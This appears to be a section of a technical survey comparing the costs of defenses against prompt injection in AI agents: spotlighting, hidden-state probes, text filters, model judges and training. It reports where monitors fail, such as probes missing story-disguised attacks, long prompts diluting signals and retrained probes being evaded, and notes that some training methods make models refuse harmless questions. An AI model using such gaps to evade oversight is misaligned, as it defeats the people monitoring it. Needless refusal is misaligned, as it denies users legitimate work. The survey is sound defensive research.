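### The extra tokens in spotlighting

Spotlighting needs no separate check, but most versions give the model more tokens to read. The cost depends on the transformation:

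- *Delimiting* adds two markers and a few sentences of instructions, however long the email is.
- *Datamarking* replaces every space with a marker. Many tokenizers normally join a space to the next word, so this adds roughly one token per word, or about 500 for a 500-word email. The longer random markers that Hines and colleagues suggest would add more.
- *Encoding* in base64 makes the text a third longer. The sample sentence used earlier grows from 21 characters to 28. The number of tokens probably grows by more than a third, because tokenizers split base64 into shorter pieces than ordinary English.

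*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's version, which inserts a token every eight characters. Eight characters of English are about two ordinary tokens, so the untrusted text grows by at least half, and by more where an inserted token splits a word. These are estimated token counts, not measured delays.

### How much computation a probe adds

A probe on the agent's own model uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

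The difference in delay is smaller. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) uses a small classifier on hidden states to detect when a model is repeating itself. Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds, while the model took 32 to 41 milliseconds to process one token. The classifier took the same time on hidden states of 1,536 and 4,096 numbers, so most of the 5 milliseconds was probably fixed software overhead.

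A probe on a separate model loses most of this advantage because that model has to process the text too. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detecting unsupported statements in a model's answers, processing the text took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center GPU, depending on the model's size. That is faster than most judges but no faster than many text filters.

### Production probes at Anthropic and Google

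The best evidence on what probes cost in large products comes from two systems that detect misuse, meaning users seeking help with weapons or hacking. The systems aren't designed to detect injections, so their costs are more relevant here than their accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared four systems for blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People tried to get past each system. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

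| System | Computation compared with the oldest system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

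An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running the model. If the oldest system in the table adds about as much, the one with the probe adds less than 1%.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on would therefore not have been refused. The system bases its final decision on both the probe's and the classifier's scores, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Testers found only one serious weakness in the system with the probe and two in the single classifier, so their exact security ranking is uncertain.

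*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a model judge. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The system used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Flash. This gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But attacks with very low probe scores never reach Flash, and the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

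### Lost usefulness on ordinary tasks

A defense can make an agent less useful even if it never blocks anything. Dong and colleagues compared their probe-triggered warning with several simpler additions to the model's input or to the start of its reasoning. The table averages the results over six models, and the last column covers runs with no attack.

| Defense | Attack success per attempt | Tasks completed |
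|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 77.4% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 18.0% | 78.1% |
| Reminder after every tool output | 8.2% | 75.9% |
| General safety statement in the reasoning at every turn | 17.6% | 68.8% |
| Injection warning in the reasoning at every turn | 2.6% | 65.9% |
| Injection warning only after a probe's alarm | 2.7% | 75.9% |

Adding the warning only after an alarm, rather than constantly, raised task completion by an average of ten percentage points. Constant warnings reduced completion most for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, which completed 29.2% of its tasks instead of 50.7%. They had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B.

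The evidence on how spotlighting affects usefulness comes from text processing rather than agent tasks. Google found that its version mostly preserved summary quality. Encoding text in base64 caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to make many more mistakes.

Some methods of training a model to resist injections reduce its usefulness more than others. RETA barely lowered task completion, while StruQ and SecAlign made models refuse many harmless questions.

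### Training and upkeep

Fitting a linear probe takes little computing, but collecting its training data takes much more. Kale and Vishwanath used about 170 GPU-hours to run their agents and extract hidden states from six models, or about 28 GPU-hours per model. An operator might need less computing, since Dong and colleagues trained a good probe with a few hundred examples.

The operator has to repeat this work for each new model. A probe has one weight for every number in a hidden state, and the length of the hidden state differs between models. Even when the lengths match, the weights don't carry over, because each model learns to represent information in its own way. Suppose an injection raises the first of two numbers in one model and the second in another. A probe with weights (1, 0) would detect it in the first model and miss it in the second. The best layer to read also varies between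 models. Further training can change a model's hidden states, so an operator should at least retest the probe after every update.

A text filter takes only text as input, so an operator can keep it when changing the agent's model. Moving the filter to a new application is harder, because unfamiliar vocabulary can shift its scores and require a new threshold.

Long inputs can make probes more expensive to train. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where harmless text diluted the signal. Another type of probe missed 1% when trained on long prompts, but this training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe they selected missed 3% after training only on short prompts.

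Most injection probes may avoid this kind of dilution because they read only the last token. But Dong et al. and Kale and Vishwanath both limited their agents to 32,000 tokens, so their results don't show how well the probes work on longer runs.

Defenses also need updating as attackers adapt, and updates can have side effects. When Rahman and Alouani retrained TaskTracker's probes to resist evasion, false alarms on clean passages more than doubled.

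### Access to the model

Text filters, judges and spotlighting work with any model, including one that a developer rents through an API. Hierarchy training requires changing the model's weights, so most developers can get it only by choosing a model that its maker has already trained this way.

Even with an open model, reading the hidden states of a running agent takes extra engineering. Kale and Vishwanath ran their agents with one program, then used a second program to run the prompts through the model again and read the hidden states. Repeating that pass in a product would lose most of the savings, so the operator would have to build the probe into the software that runs the agent.

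If a developer instead runs the probe on a separate open model, they can change the agent's model without refitting the probe, as they could with a text filter, but they have to pay to run the second model.

The table below lists the measured costs. A blank cell means that no study described here measured that cost. The probe delays come from the detectors of repetition and unsupported statements, not injection detectors.

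| Method | Delay per check | False alarms | Effect on ordinary tasks | Training and upkeep | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 1–70 ms; about 300–400 ms if it writes an explanation | 0–79% of AgentDojo's clean outputs | Stops 0–98% of AgentDojo tasks if every alarm blocks | | Text; works with any model |
| Model judge | 1.5–5.9 s | 4–5% of τ-bench's clean outputs | Stops 9–10% of τ-bench tasks if every alarm blocks | | Text; works with any model |
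| Spotlighting | | Raises no alarms | More mistakes with base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo | | Control of the prompt |
| Reminder after tool outputs | | Raises no alarms | Completion falls from 77.4% to 75.9% | | Control of the prompt |
| Training the model | | Raises no alarms | Completion falls from 61.9% to 60.8% with RETA | | Model weights |
| Probe on the agent's model | About 5 ms | 1–7% of normal outputs in new applications, with matched negatives and a carried-over threshold | Completion falls from 77.4% to 75.9% with a triggered warning | About 28 GPU-hours per model, mostly for data | Hidden states; refit for each model |
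| Probe on a separate model | 60–198 ms | | | | Text and an open model |
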